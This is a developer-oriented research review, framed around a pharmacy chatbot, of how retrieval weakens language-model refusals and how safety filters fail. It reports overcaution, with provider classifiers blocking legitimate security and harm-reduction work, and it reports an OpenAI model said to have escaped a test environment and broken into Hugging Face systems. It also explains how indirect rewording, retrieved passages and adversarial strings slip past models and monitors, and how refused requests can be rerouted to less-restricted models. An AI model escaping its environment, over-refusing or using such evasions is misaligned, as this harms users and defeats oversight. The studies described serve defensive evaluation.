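An unsafe document was much more likely than a safe one to lead to an unsafe answer, but unsafe documents were so rare that 82% of the unsafe answers came from safe documents. Removing every unsafe document from the collection would therefore have prevented less than a fifth of the unsafe answers.

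This conclusion depends on the labels. A passage counted as unsafe only if two classifiers agreed, so some harmful passages probably ended up in the safe group. But mislabelling alone would produce the 7.9% rate only if about a quarter of the "safe" sets were wrongly labelled, assuming that truly harmless documents left the rate at 0.3% and wrongly labelled ones raised it to 31.5%. An and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the labelling worked well.

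Retrieval also changed which subjects were risky. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven of 16 categories, such as malware and tailored financial advice, when it had no documents, and in all 16 when it had them. A single passage was enough to change models' behaviour, and more passages tended to make it worse.

### How a safe document leads to an unsafe answer

An and colleagues read a sample of these cases. In some, the model repurposed the passage, turning a text about how police track vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit, and a text on countering climate change denial into material for a speech promoting denial. In others, the model added harmful details from its training, although its instructions were to use only the documents. Without documents, the same model did not give those details.

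The researchers suspect that this happens because safety tuning mostly uses bare questions, while retrieval gives the model a different task, summarising sources. The model may treat the relevant passages as a sign that the subject is acceptable and, once it has started to answer, may use everything it knows to be helpful. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The researchers also found that the difference between the two tasks can hinder an attacker. They used software to search for strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer questions it had refused. Most strings that worked on the model alone failed once it had documents. So a developer who tests the model alone may miss some dangers and worry about others that the finished application doesn't have.

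### Do the documents have to contain the answer?

Wikipedia passages about a dangerous subject can differ in how much they reveal, and An and colleagues' search did not control for that. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose which documents the models received. They collected harmful questions, each answered by a particular Wikipedia article, and put 346 of them to five small open-weight models under four conditions: with no documents, with the article that contains the answer, with articles on the same topic that don't, and with random articles on subjects like gardens and birds.

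The table shows how often each model gave the specific harmful information that the question asked for.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | On topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

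These figures measure whether the information was correct and present. The researchers also used three safety classifiers to judge whether each response was harmful. The classifiers gave lower rates, partly because a plain description of a historical crime could contain the answer without being flagged as harmful. By that measure too, all five models did worst when a document contained the answer.

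The benchmark confirms that a model that behaves well without documents may not do so with them. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1 were the safest models both with and without retrieval, but Qwen-2.5 was the third safest without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer. For Qwen-2.5 and Ministral-3, harmful responses about suicide and self-harm also became more common with retrieval. The pharmacy's case is worryingly similar, because its leaflet states the maximum dose.

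The results for on-topic documents differ from An and colleagues'. Compared with no documents, judged harm rose clearly for Qwen-2.5 and very slightly for Phi-4, and was about the same or lower for the other three models. The kind of question may explain part of the difference. A model can write a misleading speech from any article on the subject, but it can't extract a specific fact that isn't there, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* includes only requests for facts. *RAG-Safety-Bench* also screened documents more strictly, using an automated check to exclude any on-topic set that partly answered the question. An and colleagues' classifiers judged whether a passage was unsafe, so some of their "safe" passages may have contained useful pieces of an answer.

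Every model was safer with random documents than with no documents. This rules out the simple explanation that any long input weakens safety tuning. But many of the refusals had nothing to do with safety, so the improvement is less reassuring than it looks.

### Unwilling or just uninformed?

Indira Saravanan and Fraser sorted refusals by the reason the model gave. Without documents, Phi-4 refused on ethical grounds to answer a question about a way of causing fatal car accidents, and suggested where to seek help. With random documents, it replied that the texts were about gardening and did not mention the subject. Both responses withhold the information, and most safety scores would rate them equally. Refusals for lack of information became more common with on-topic documents and more common still with random ones.

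The difference matters for the pharmacy. Suppose a customer asks something that suggests a risk of self-harm, and no leaflet covers it. If the assistant replies "Our leaflets don't mention this", it reveals nothing dangerous, but it doesn't refer the customer to the helpline. If someone later adds a leaflet on the subject, the assistant may start to answer, even though nobody has changed the model or the system prompt.

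An automated classifier sorted the refusals and agreed with human reviewers about 85% of the time. When they disagreed, the human almost always thought the model had not refused. Some responses began by saying that the documents lacked the information and then supplied it anyway.

The three safety classifiers disagreed more. They marked 14%, 17% and 20% of responses as unsafe overall, but differed much more on particular subjects. Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of responses about fraud, while WildGuard flagged 16%. For chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33% and Meta's LlamaGuard 16%. The conditions ranked in broadly the same order under all three classifiers. A developer can therefore trust a comparison within one study more than a single percentage from it, and has reason to be wary of comparing percentages between studies.

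### Pages that warn against the harm

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, varied what a document says about the harmful request. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and rated each page from 1 (opposes the harmful act) to 5 (helps with it). Eight open-weight models fetched a page and responded. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

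| Page the model fetched | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |
| On topic, opposes the act | 2.25 |
| On topic, neutral | 2.71 |
| On topic, helps with the act | 2.91 |

Even retrieved pages of warnings made responses more harmful on average. In one case, Qwen-2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat but wrote a detailed one after fetching a fire-safety page on how to evacuate a building during a threat.

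Since that page contained no threats, the details must have come from the model. Nawal and colleagues looked for this pattern in two Qwen models. When a warning page led to a more harmful response, about 90% of the response's three-word sequences did not appear in the page. They then rewrote the pages, replacing words about the dangerous subject with neutral ones but keeping the warnings. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the estimated probability of a refusal was 92% with no page, 30% with the original page, 81% with the rewritten page and 79% with an unrelated page.

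This is good evidence for one of the routes An and colleagues described, in which relevant text leads the model to release information it already has. The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers ran the rewriting test on cases where the page had already raised the harm score, so the drop would be smaller for a typical request. They also estimated refusals crudely, from the first word of the response, such as "Sorry" or "I".

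The results also help explain why *RAG-Safety-Bench* found so little harm from on-topic documents. Three models appear in both studies. Warning pages raised the average score for Qwen-2.5-7B from 1.97 to 2.90 but made no statistically reliable difference for Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B. That matches *RAG-Safety-Bench*, where Qwen was the exception. Nawal and colleagues tested eight models, and the average rise was about 0.7 points for the four in the Qwen family and 0.2 for the other four. So whether a harmless leaflet weakens refusals depends a lot on the model, and the pharmacy can't assume that a new model will behave like the old one.

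The timing of retrieval had a smaller effect. Models scored 2.66 when they fetched the page in response to the harmful request, and 2.47 when the researchers pasted the same text into the prompt. They scored 2.44 when they fetched the page in response to a harmless instruction and received the harmful request afterwards. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model that has already acted on a request is less likely to refuse it. The pharmacy's code searches before the model sees anything, so it avoids this effect.

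Common ways of trimming documents did not restore safety. Replacing pages with summaries left the harm score 0.58 points above the score without retrieval. Supplying only the passages most relevant to the request, as many applications do, left it 0.88 points above. Both methods keep the on-topic material, which is what makes retrieval useful. Filters may not compensate, since their results can also depend on which documents accompany the request.

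### Models that do their own searching

In some applications, called search agents, the model decides whether to search and what to search for. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that searched Wikipedia or the web with the same models without retrieval. It also tested a safety prompt that told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests from one of the paper's two test sets.

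| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Wikipedia with safety prompt | Web | Web with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 84% | 55% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 97% | 88% | 87% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 79% | 83% | 78% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 81% | 87% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

Every model refused less with retrieval. Adding the safety prompt increased refusals in most cases but rarely restored them to their level without retrieval. In three of the ten comparisons, refusals fell when the prompt was added, by nine points for GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia and slightly in the other two. With around a hundred requests per set, some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, a developer should not rely on a line in the system prompt to undo the effect of retrieval.

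Yu and colleagues also found that one retrieved document was enough to lower refusals, and that ten documents with repeated searches lowered them only a little more. Tripling the share of relevant documents that the search found often helped slightly but did not restore safety. They concluded that the loss of safety was largely independent of what the model retrieved. Their experiments don't support so broad a conclusion, because they did not compare on-topic documents with unrelated ones. In the two 2026 studies that made this comparison, the harm mostly disappeared when the documents were unrelated.

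*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 313 harmful instructions with and without retrieval. Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful responses 14% of the time without retrieval, 27% as an agent that could choose whether to search, and 51% when the system always added documents. Training the agent to answer trivia questions better raised its rate to 36% and made it search more often, although the training contained nothing harmful. The larger Qwen-2.5-14B was no more harmful on this test as an untrained agent than without retrieval (8% against 9%), but always adding documents raised its rate to 17%.

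Blocking unsafe searches reduced the trained 7B agent's rate of harmful responses only from 36% to 31%, and removing unsafe documents reduced it only to 35%. Rewarding the agent during training for safe answers and safe searches, as well as for correct answers, reduced the rate to 0.2% with no loss of accuracy on trivia. This was partly because the agent searched in response to only 5% of the harmful instructions, down from 69%. The same training worked less well on a 3B model, which still gave harmful responses 15% of the time.

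This suggests that retrieval doesn't have to make a model less safe. But the fix depends on how the model is trained, which the pharmacy doesn't control. The pharmacy can restrict what the model searches, or ask the provider whether the model's safety tuning included tasks with documents.

Agents that keep records of their past work face a related problem. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that retrieved notes on earlier, harmless tasks and then responded unsafely where they had previously responded safely. The notes described actions to carry out, which could lead an agent to act in a sensitive situation when it would otherwise have been cautious. An application that uses such an agent can become less safe as it accumulates experience, even if no one updates it.

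### When documents cause false refusals

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) paired harmless and harmful questions on medicine, chemistry and general subjects with documents that contained varying amounts of harmful text. The harmful text could trigger refusals of harmless questions, depending on its amount and arrangement, the subject and the model. For example, a model could refuse to answer a customer with toothache if the search returns three passages about overdose along with the one about dosage.

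Maskey and colleagues reduced these refusals by adjusting the model's internal numerical representations while it was running. A developer who has access only to a provider's API can't do that, but can change which passages the search returns and how many.

Maskey and colleagues' results show that retrieval doesn't always make models more willing to answer. But most of the studies of harmful questions didn't measure how often models refused sensitive but harmless questions when given the same documents. They therefore can't show whether retrieval mainly changes a model's threshold for refusing or makes it worse at telling harmful questions from harmless ones.

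### Instructions hidden in documents

All of these results assume that nobody has tampered with the documents. Someone who can add or edit a document may also hide instructions for the model in it. McCauley and colleagues' tests showed that training models to rank instructions by source gives only partial protection. The risk depends mostly on who can write to the application's sources. Leaflets that only the chain's pharmacists can edit carry little risk, while an assistant that reads the open web or customers' files takes in text from strangers with every request. A developer can limit who adds documents, mark clearly where each one begins and ends, and avoid giving the model powers that a stranger could misuse through hidden instructions, such as sending messages or changing records.

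### Which results cover commercial models?

Most of the models in these experiments are small and open-weight, while the pharmacy buys access to a large commercial one. The commercial models tested usually became less safe too, but by widely varying amounts. In An and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to about 13%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.3% to about 1%. Nawal and colleagues found that warning pages raised the harm scores of all six commercial or very large models they tried. Scores rose by 0.61 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which still refused most of the requests outright.

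None of these tests covers the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were selling in late 2026. The small increases for the better-protected models suggest that newer ones could do well, but the two Gemini models show that models from well-known providers don't always do so. Vollmer and colleagues' results for GPT-5 are more recent, but they measure accuracy, not refusals.

The gap exists partly because of the providers' rules. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have violated the terms of service, and they did not want to lose access. They have asked researchers inside the companies to run the benchmark and publish the results.

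## How much does a filter add to a model that already refuses?

Retrieval can lead a model to answer requests it would otherwise have refused, and a developer may hope that a filter will catch those requests. A filter only helps when it blocks a request that the model would have answered. If the pharmacy's filter blocks a request that the model would have refused, the customer gets no harmful answer with or without the filter, so a filter can catch many harmful requests and still help little.

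### How a filter reaches a verdict

Every filter applies a policy, a description of what counts as harmful, but many filters learn it from labeled examples rather than from written text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the makers of a traditional classifier label thousands of examples according to a policy, and the classifier learns to reproduce the labels. To change the policy, they have to retrain the classifier.

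A filter usually outputs a score, which the developer compares with a threshold. OpenAI's free moderation service gives each text a score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories. Three of these concern self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, a stated intention, and instructions. The pharmacy could therefore set a low threshold for showing the helpline when a user states an intention, and a higher threshold for the other two categories. The scores measure confidence that a text fits a category, not severity, so a text that scores 0.9 isn't necessarily more dangerous than one that scores 0.5. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* shows how to set such thresholds in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding filters to an application.

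Meta's Llama Guard models are language models that write "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories that the text violates. Microsoft's model catalogue entry *Llama Guard 3 8B* says that the probability of the first output token can serve as the score. Llama Guard 3 covers 14 categories of hazard, and Llama Guard 4 also checks images, according to NVIDIA. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that treats controversial cases as unsafe and a loose mode that treats them as safe.

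With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer sends a written policy along with the content, and the model reasons about how the policy applies to the content before it gives a conclusion. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) includes advice on writing such policies.

An input filter has to predict from the question alone whether an answer would do harm. An output filter checks the answer before the customer reads it. This can be easier, because an alarming question about overdose may get a harmless answer from a leaflet. But OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so a crude output filter could block the pharmacy's own helpline message.

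Output filters also have a timing problem. When an application displays an answer while the model is still writing it, OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the answer is complete. One version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as it appears and flags the answer after two suspicious tokens in a row, but it is slightly less accurate than the version that reads the whole text.

### The misses that matter

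Let a be the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and let m be the share of those answered requests that the filter misses. Then

share of harmful requests that get through = a × m.

Tests of filters usually report the miss rate across all harmful requests instead of m. That rate can substitute for m only if the filter's misses are statistically independent of the model's refusals.

In one experiment, multiplying the filter's miss rate by the model's answer rate came close to predicting the share of harmful requests that got an answer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a filter called Jev in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that refuses little. Alone, the model answered 527 of 720 harmful requests (73.2%). Jev blocked 698 of the 720 and missed 22 (3.1%). The model answered 17 of those 22, so 2.4% of all the requests got an answer.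 Multiplying the two rates gives 2.2%, which is close because the model answered the requests Jev missed about as often (77%) as it answered requests overall.

Most of these requests were easy to recognise. The 520 from a test set called AdvBench had an average Jev score of 0.98, and 0.4% of them got through, compared with 7.5% of the 200 harmful requests from XSTest. A request counted as "answered" whenever the response contained no typical refusal phrase. One of the researchers read 40 of the model's unfiltered answers and found 34 of them harmful.

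### When the model and the filter miss the same requests

The result looks different when the model refuses well and the requests are less blunt. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and prepared three versions of each, which asked for the same thing but differed in how openly they stated the aim. Karne put each version to Google's Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted the version as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the bluntest versions, 71 of the plainly worded ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

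The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded indirectly. For 86% of these requests, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful by the standard of the blunt version.

Karne then tested seven filters, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from real conversations. Four read the text of the request, and three read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the request. Developers who use a commercial API can't normally see activations. On the indirect versions, the filters flagged requests the model refused 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as requests it answered.

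Qwen3Guard shows what this does to the calculation. The model answered 340 of the 647 indirect requests (52.6%), and Qwen3Guard flagged 40% of all of them. If its misses were unrelated to the model's refusals, the share getting through would be

0.5255 × (1 − 0.40) ≈ 31.5%.

But Qwen3Guard flagged only 26% of the requests that the model answered, so the actual share is

0.5255 × (1 − 0.26) ≈ 38.9%.

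That is about 252 requests instead of 204. Qwen3Guard still helps, since 340 would get through without it. But of the 257 requests that Qwen3Guard flagged, the model had refused about 169 on all eight attempts.

The table repeats the calculation for all seven filters, using Karne's rounded figures. The last two columns give shares of all 647 indirect requests.

| Filter | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged | Would get through if misses were unrelated to refusals | Gets through |
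|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 22% | 24% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 24% | 28% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 32% | 39% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 45% | 50% |
| Latent Guard (activations) | 66% | 24% | 29% | 40% |
| Attention probe (activations) | 71% | 22% | 29% | 41% |
| Linear probe (activations) | 67% | 21% | 30% | 42% |

A developer who compared only overall catch rates could choose the wrong filter. The linear probe flagged more of the indirect requests than Qwen3Guard did (43% against 40%), but it missed more of the ones that a model answered.

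Karne pooled the four text filters and found that they caught refused requests more often than answered ones in all eight subject categories, which include fraud, violence and misinformation. Differences in severity within a category could explain some of this gap, since the model may answer the milder requests, which filters are right to let pass. But most of the answers were harmful, so severity probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

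The gap in real traffic is harder to estimate. The model answered only 9.3% of the requests in the test sets' original wording, and eight attempts give it more chances to comply than it gets from a customer who asks once. Self-harm, the pharmacy's main worry, is not among the eight categories. But a customer in distress may well hint at a plan rather than state it, and the filters did worst on indirect wording.

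The likely cause is that both the model and the filters treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne measured how strongly the activations inside Gemma and Qwen3Guard registered harm, and found that this fell in both models as the wording softened. Karne then shifted Qwen3Guard's activations by the average difference between indirect and blunt requests, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard flagged all of the answered requests in the test, up from 26%. A shift calculated from harmless requests alone raised the figure to 96%, so directness by itself can change the verdict. Karne tried this on only one filter and does not regard it as proof.

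### Would a second filter help?

Running two filters together would close much of the gap if they missed different requests. Karne tested every pair of the seven filters on the 344 requests that got an answer when worded more softly. The best single filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, let 153 of them through. The best pair let through 108, with a request blocked if either filter flagged it.

Most of that gain came from blocking more requests overall, including harmless ones. Two filters, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, together flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. When Karne lowered gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold until it also flagged 1.8%, that filter alone let through 116 harmful requests. At a combined false-alarm rate of 1%, no pair of this kind beat the best single filter, and a stack of all seven let through 184 harmful requests. Averaging two filters' scores beat the best single filter for only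 one of the 21 pairs. A pharmacy that wants to stop more harmful requests should therefore try a lower threshold before it pays for a second filter.

Retraining helped much more. Karne further trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests in all three wordings and tested it on requests it had not seen. It caught 98% of answered indirect requests, up from 24%, but it also began to flag 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. All the indirect examples in its training had been harmful, so it had learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm.

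Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings cut those false alarms to 1.1% and still left the catch rate at .89. The retrained filter's average catch rate on 24 other test sets also rose, from .44 to .55. But it flagged 9.4% of harmless requests that contain an alarming word, up from 0.4%, and a more elaborate version of the training reduced that only to 4.8%.

Training a filter on safe requests that resemble harmful ones, to reduce false alarms, can make it miss more harmful requests. Karne added 1,350 such safe requests from a test set called OR-Bench to the training data of a filter that had seen the harmful requests only in their original wording. The share of indirect harmful requests it caught, among those the model answered, fell from .42 to .04. Many of the safe examples were indirect, so the filter learned to treat indirect wording as harmless. A developer who runs an open-weight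 filter could follow the more successful recipe using requests from its own application. Only the supplier can retrain a filter bought as a service.

### Filters that read retrieved documents

Adding retrieved documents to a request can also change a filter's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five relevant Wikipedia passages. Three of the models were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, instructed to act as filters.

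The passages didn't change what the query asked for, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. On average, 10.9% of them flipped, with rates from 3% to 24% depending on the guard model. Of those flips, 72% went from right to wrong. As a result, the share of harmful queries that the filters missed rose by about seven percentage points.

To test output filters, She et al. collected about 54,000 responses from eight models and had each guard model judge them with and without the passages included. Adding the passages flipped 8.4% of verdicts. The researchers labelled 150 of the flips by hand, and 64% had gone from right to wrong.

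A single passage was enough to cause most of the flipped verdicts. Random passages usually flipped verdicts less often than relevant ones, but they flipped Llama Guard 4's verdicts on queries more often. On 1,569 safe queries, about two thirds of the flips in input verdicts corrected a false alarm. The passages therefore seem to push input filters towards "safe", much as a looser threshold would.

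Retrieval can therefore raise m as well as a. An and colleagues showed its effect on models' answers, but neither they nor She and colleagues measured m and a together.

Simple fixes helped little. More reasoning reduced the larger gpt-oss model's flips by only 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. Telling the filters to ignore the documents reduced flips for several of them, but for four of the five input filters, a larger share of the remaining flips were from a right verdict to a wrong one.

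The pharmacy can avoid part of the problem by keeping retrieved leaflets out of its own safety checks. Its input filter runs before the document search, so it never receives a leaflet. The output safety check can use only the question and answer, while a separate step compares doses with the leaflet. But the pharmacy can't rearrange the provider's checks, and Anthropic's also cover the retrieved text. She et al. didn't test any provider's built-in checks.

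### How false refusals add up

Each added layer can also stop harmless requests, and a customer gets an answer only if every layer lets the question through. If layer i wrongly stops a share fᵢ of harmless requests, and the layers err independently of one another, the total share stopped is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ).

Even if each filter wrongly blocks only a small share of harmless text, the errors add up across layers. *PGuard* (2026) tested variants of a new filter on harmless text from real traffic, and they blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of queries and 2.3% to 2.8% of responses. Suppose the pharmacy's input filter wrongly stops 4% of questions, its output filter stops 2.5%, and the provider's checks and the model itself each stop 1%. If the layers make these mistakes independently, about 826 out of 10,000 harmless questions go unanswered. If the other layers would stop only questions that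 the input filter also stops, the number is 400. Overlap between layers is a disadvantage with harmful requests, because each added layer catches fewer new ones, but with harmless questions it means that fewer customers are wrongly refused.

The formula assumes that adding a layer doesn't change how the others behave. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested that assumption with seven layers around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, using 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones.

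| Set-up | Harmless requests without an answer |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 8% |
| Model with a guard model | 26% |
| Requests that at least one of the seven layers stopped when tested separately | 60% |
| All seven layers together | 83% |

The full stack refused 23 requests that no layer had stopped on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the combined effect of two layers that change how the model generates its answer. One is a system prompt that encourages refusal. The other sends the model several slightly garbled copies of the request and follows the majority of the responses.

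This stack's measured rate of 83% is higher than the roughly 68% that the independence formula predicts when it counts the model's own refusals only once. Each layer's rate includes the 8% that the model refuses by itself, so applying the formula directly to those rates counts these refusals seven times and gives 81%.

The full stack refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench. Few real applications would refuse so many, because both sets of requests resemble harmful ones and few developers would combine these seven layers. But the experiment does show that a developer can't predict how often a finished application will refuse harmless requests from tests of its parts.

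A false-alarm rate also doesn't carry over from one kind of traffic to another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold of one filter, which read the model's activations, so that it blocked 1% of general instructions. At the same threshold, it blocked 26% of the 100 harmless requests. The pharmacy's customers ask about overdoses and drug interactions all day, so the pharmacy should measure false alarms on their questions.

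Developers can avoid some false refusals by using the second check only for uncertain cases. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's first set-up, Jev blocked every request that scored 0.5 or more, and false refusals rose from 1.2% to 10.8% of 250 harmless requests. In another set-up, Jev blocked only requests that scored 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3. When a score fell in between, the model answered and Jev checked the answer. False refusals fell to 4.0%, but the share of harmful requests getting through rose from 2.4% to 5.6%. Only 8% of all requests needed the second check.

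Most of that change came from the looser threshold. With the same input thresholds but no output check, 6.5% of harmful requests would have got through and only 1.6% of harmless ones would have gone unanswered. The output check stopped seven answers to harmful requests and six to harmless ones.

### What filters can do that refusals can't

Even on indirect wording, the best filter in Karne's test caught more than half of the requests that the model answered. A filter can add much more when it enforces a rule that the provider never trained the model to follow. Without the pharmacy's own rules, for example, a general-purpose model would answer nearly every request for the name of a prescription medicine. In the formula, a is then close to 1, and almost everything the filter catches is something the model would have answered. The system prompt already forbids such recommendations, but models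 don't always follow it, and a filter can catch many of the cases where they don't.

The pharmacy can also change its filter without waiting for the provider to retrain the model. With gpt-oss-safeguard, it could edit the written policy on the day a regulator changes the rules. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally. It often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. The company acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than such a tool. It also says that reasoning about a policy takes time and computing power, so it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content needs the slower check.

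A filter also provides categories and scores, which OpenAI recommends using for logs, audit trails and queues for human review, whereas a model's refusal is only text. A pharmacist could review the week's borderline cases to see whether the filter's threshold is blocking the wrong customers.

A text filter gives the same verdict on a request whichever model it is used with, but its value still depends on the model. When Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, the new model answered 482 of the indirect requests, compared with 340 for the earlier model. The number of requests that were refused in blunt wording but got past gpt-oss-safeguard and were answered in softer wording rose from 153 to 195.

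A developer who switches models therefore has to measure the filter's contribution again. One way is to turn off the application's filter, run a set of harmful test requests several times, and keep the ones that the assistant answers. The share of those requests that the filter catches shows how much it adds. Any provider filters that the developer can't switch off will also run during the test, which is appropriate because customers will face them too.

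The filter can change as well. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that developers who rely on its scores may need to recalibrate their thresholds. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the service, lists a dated version of the filter alongside one called "latest".

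## What happens when the provider's safety rules do not fit the application?

The pharmacy can change its own filter's policy, but not the provider's rules. Those rules may block something the pharmacy needs, or allow something it has to prevent. The provider may also send a blocked request to another model, or weaken the answer without telling anyone.

### What developers can and can't change

The ranking of instructions in OpenAI's *Model Spec* also determines which rules a developer can change.

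| Type of rule | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only OpenAI, by revising its written rules | No help with creating biological weapons |
| System | Only OpenAI, for instance to suit a product | Behaviour that depends on the user's age |
| Developer and user defaults | The developer, and for some defaults also the user, by explicit instruction | Truthful and objective answers |
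| Guideline | The developer or the user, even by implication | No swearing, unless the user asks for a realistic pirate |

Developers can make a model stricter in almost any way they like. OpenAI allows this because it expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. The pharmacy can therefore stop the model from recommending prescription medicines without asking permission. It can also loosen the defaults. For example, it could have the model play a customer with false beliefs about antibiotics in a staff training exercise. OpenAI wants developers to make changes to truthfulness explicit, so that a prompt's tone doesn't change what the model presents as fact.

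The argument from competition applies only to safety rules that are too strict. Customers notice when an assistant refuses too much, and they can go elsewhere. They are less likely to notice when it allows too much, especially if the user is a child and the parent who paid isn't watching.

Some of OpenAI's commitments cover only its own products. OpenAI says ChatGPT's users should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but it only encourages API developers to follow the same principle. If the pharmacy restricts its assistant to the leaflets and no leaflet covers an emergency, the pharmacy has to supply the emergency information itself.

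Anthropic gives developers less control over its filters than Microsoft does. On Anthropic's API, the developer's main choice is what happens after a classifier declines a request. Anthropic sets the safeguards separately for each model and subject, according to what the model can do. A more capable Claude model may therefore refuse a question that an older one answers.

### When the provider blocks legitimate work

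An explanation of how malware works is useful both to people who defend networks and to people who attack them. Anthropic permits routine security tasks on the Fable models but warns users that its classifiers will often block those tasks. It also advises against using these models for professional biology research and drug development, and describes the blocks as intentionally broad.

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, uses the term "safety penalty" for the disadvantage defenders face when models refuse their requests. Its main example is from July 2026, when an OpenAI model whose safeguards were off for a test escaped from the test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed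 its response. Talos argues that most organisations lack the expertise to switch so quickly, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them.

A charity that advises people who use drugs could have a similar problem. To prevent overdoses, it has to answer questions about doses and dangerous combinations, which a would-be poisoner might also ask. The charity knows who uses its service, but the provider sees only the text of their messages.

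It is hard to tell how often providers block legitimate work. Talos gives no refusal rates and recommends that organisations measure their own. Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cybersecurity classifier is wrong more often than its biology and AI-development classifiers. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests that those classifiers block before any output, because false positives are rarest in biology and AI development. It doesn't charge for requests that the cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage.

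AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a short news digest, reports that Fable 5's score on one benchmark fell by about 10 points after Anthropic tightened its filters in the summer of 2026, with the largest drop on tasks that involved monitoring running software. A single benchmark is weak evidence about any particular application, but the result fits Talos's complaint that filters can interfere with ordinary technical work.

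Sometimes the developer's own instructions trigger the block. Suppose the pharmacists want to check the assistant's work, so the developer adds "Write out your full reasoning before you answer" to the system prompt. Anthropic has a classifier for requests for a model to reproduce its internal reasoning, which a competitor could use to train another model. The classifier also covers the system prompt, so the added instruction could cause it to block a customer's question about cough syrup. Anthropic recommends no substitute model for this category and charges for the refusal. The developer has to change the prompt, for example by asking for a short explanation and the supporting evidence.

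Talos suggests several ways around refusals. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines, which gives it full control but requires expensive hardware and scarce skills. It can rent machines from a host that adds no filters, but these are often in short supply. The cheapest option is to keep the commercial model for most work and have a program send refused requests to a less restricted model.

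That last option could be sensible for a security team whose members all have a professional reason to study malware, but it would be reckless for the pharmacy. Some of the refused requests will come from people who intend to harm themselves, and the program would send those requests to a model with fewer safeguards. A better response to a refusal would be a fixed message from the pharmacy with the emergency number, the helpline and a way to reach a pharmacist.

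### When the provider allows what the application must forbid

Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default in 2025. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it and other talking toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. They asked the toys about dangerous objects and adult subjects, both in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

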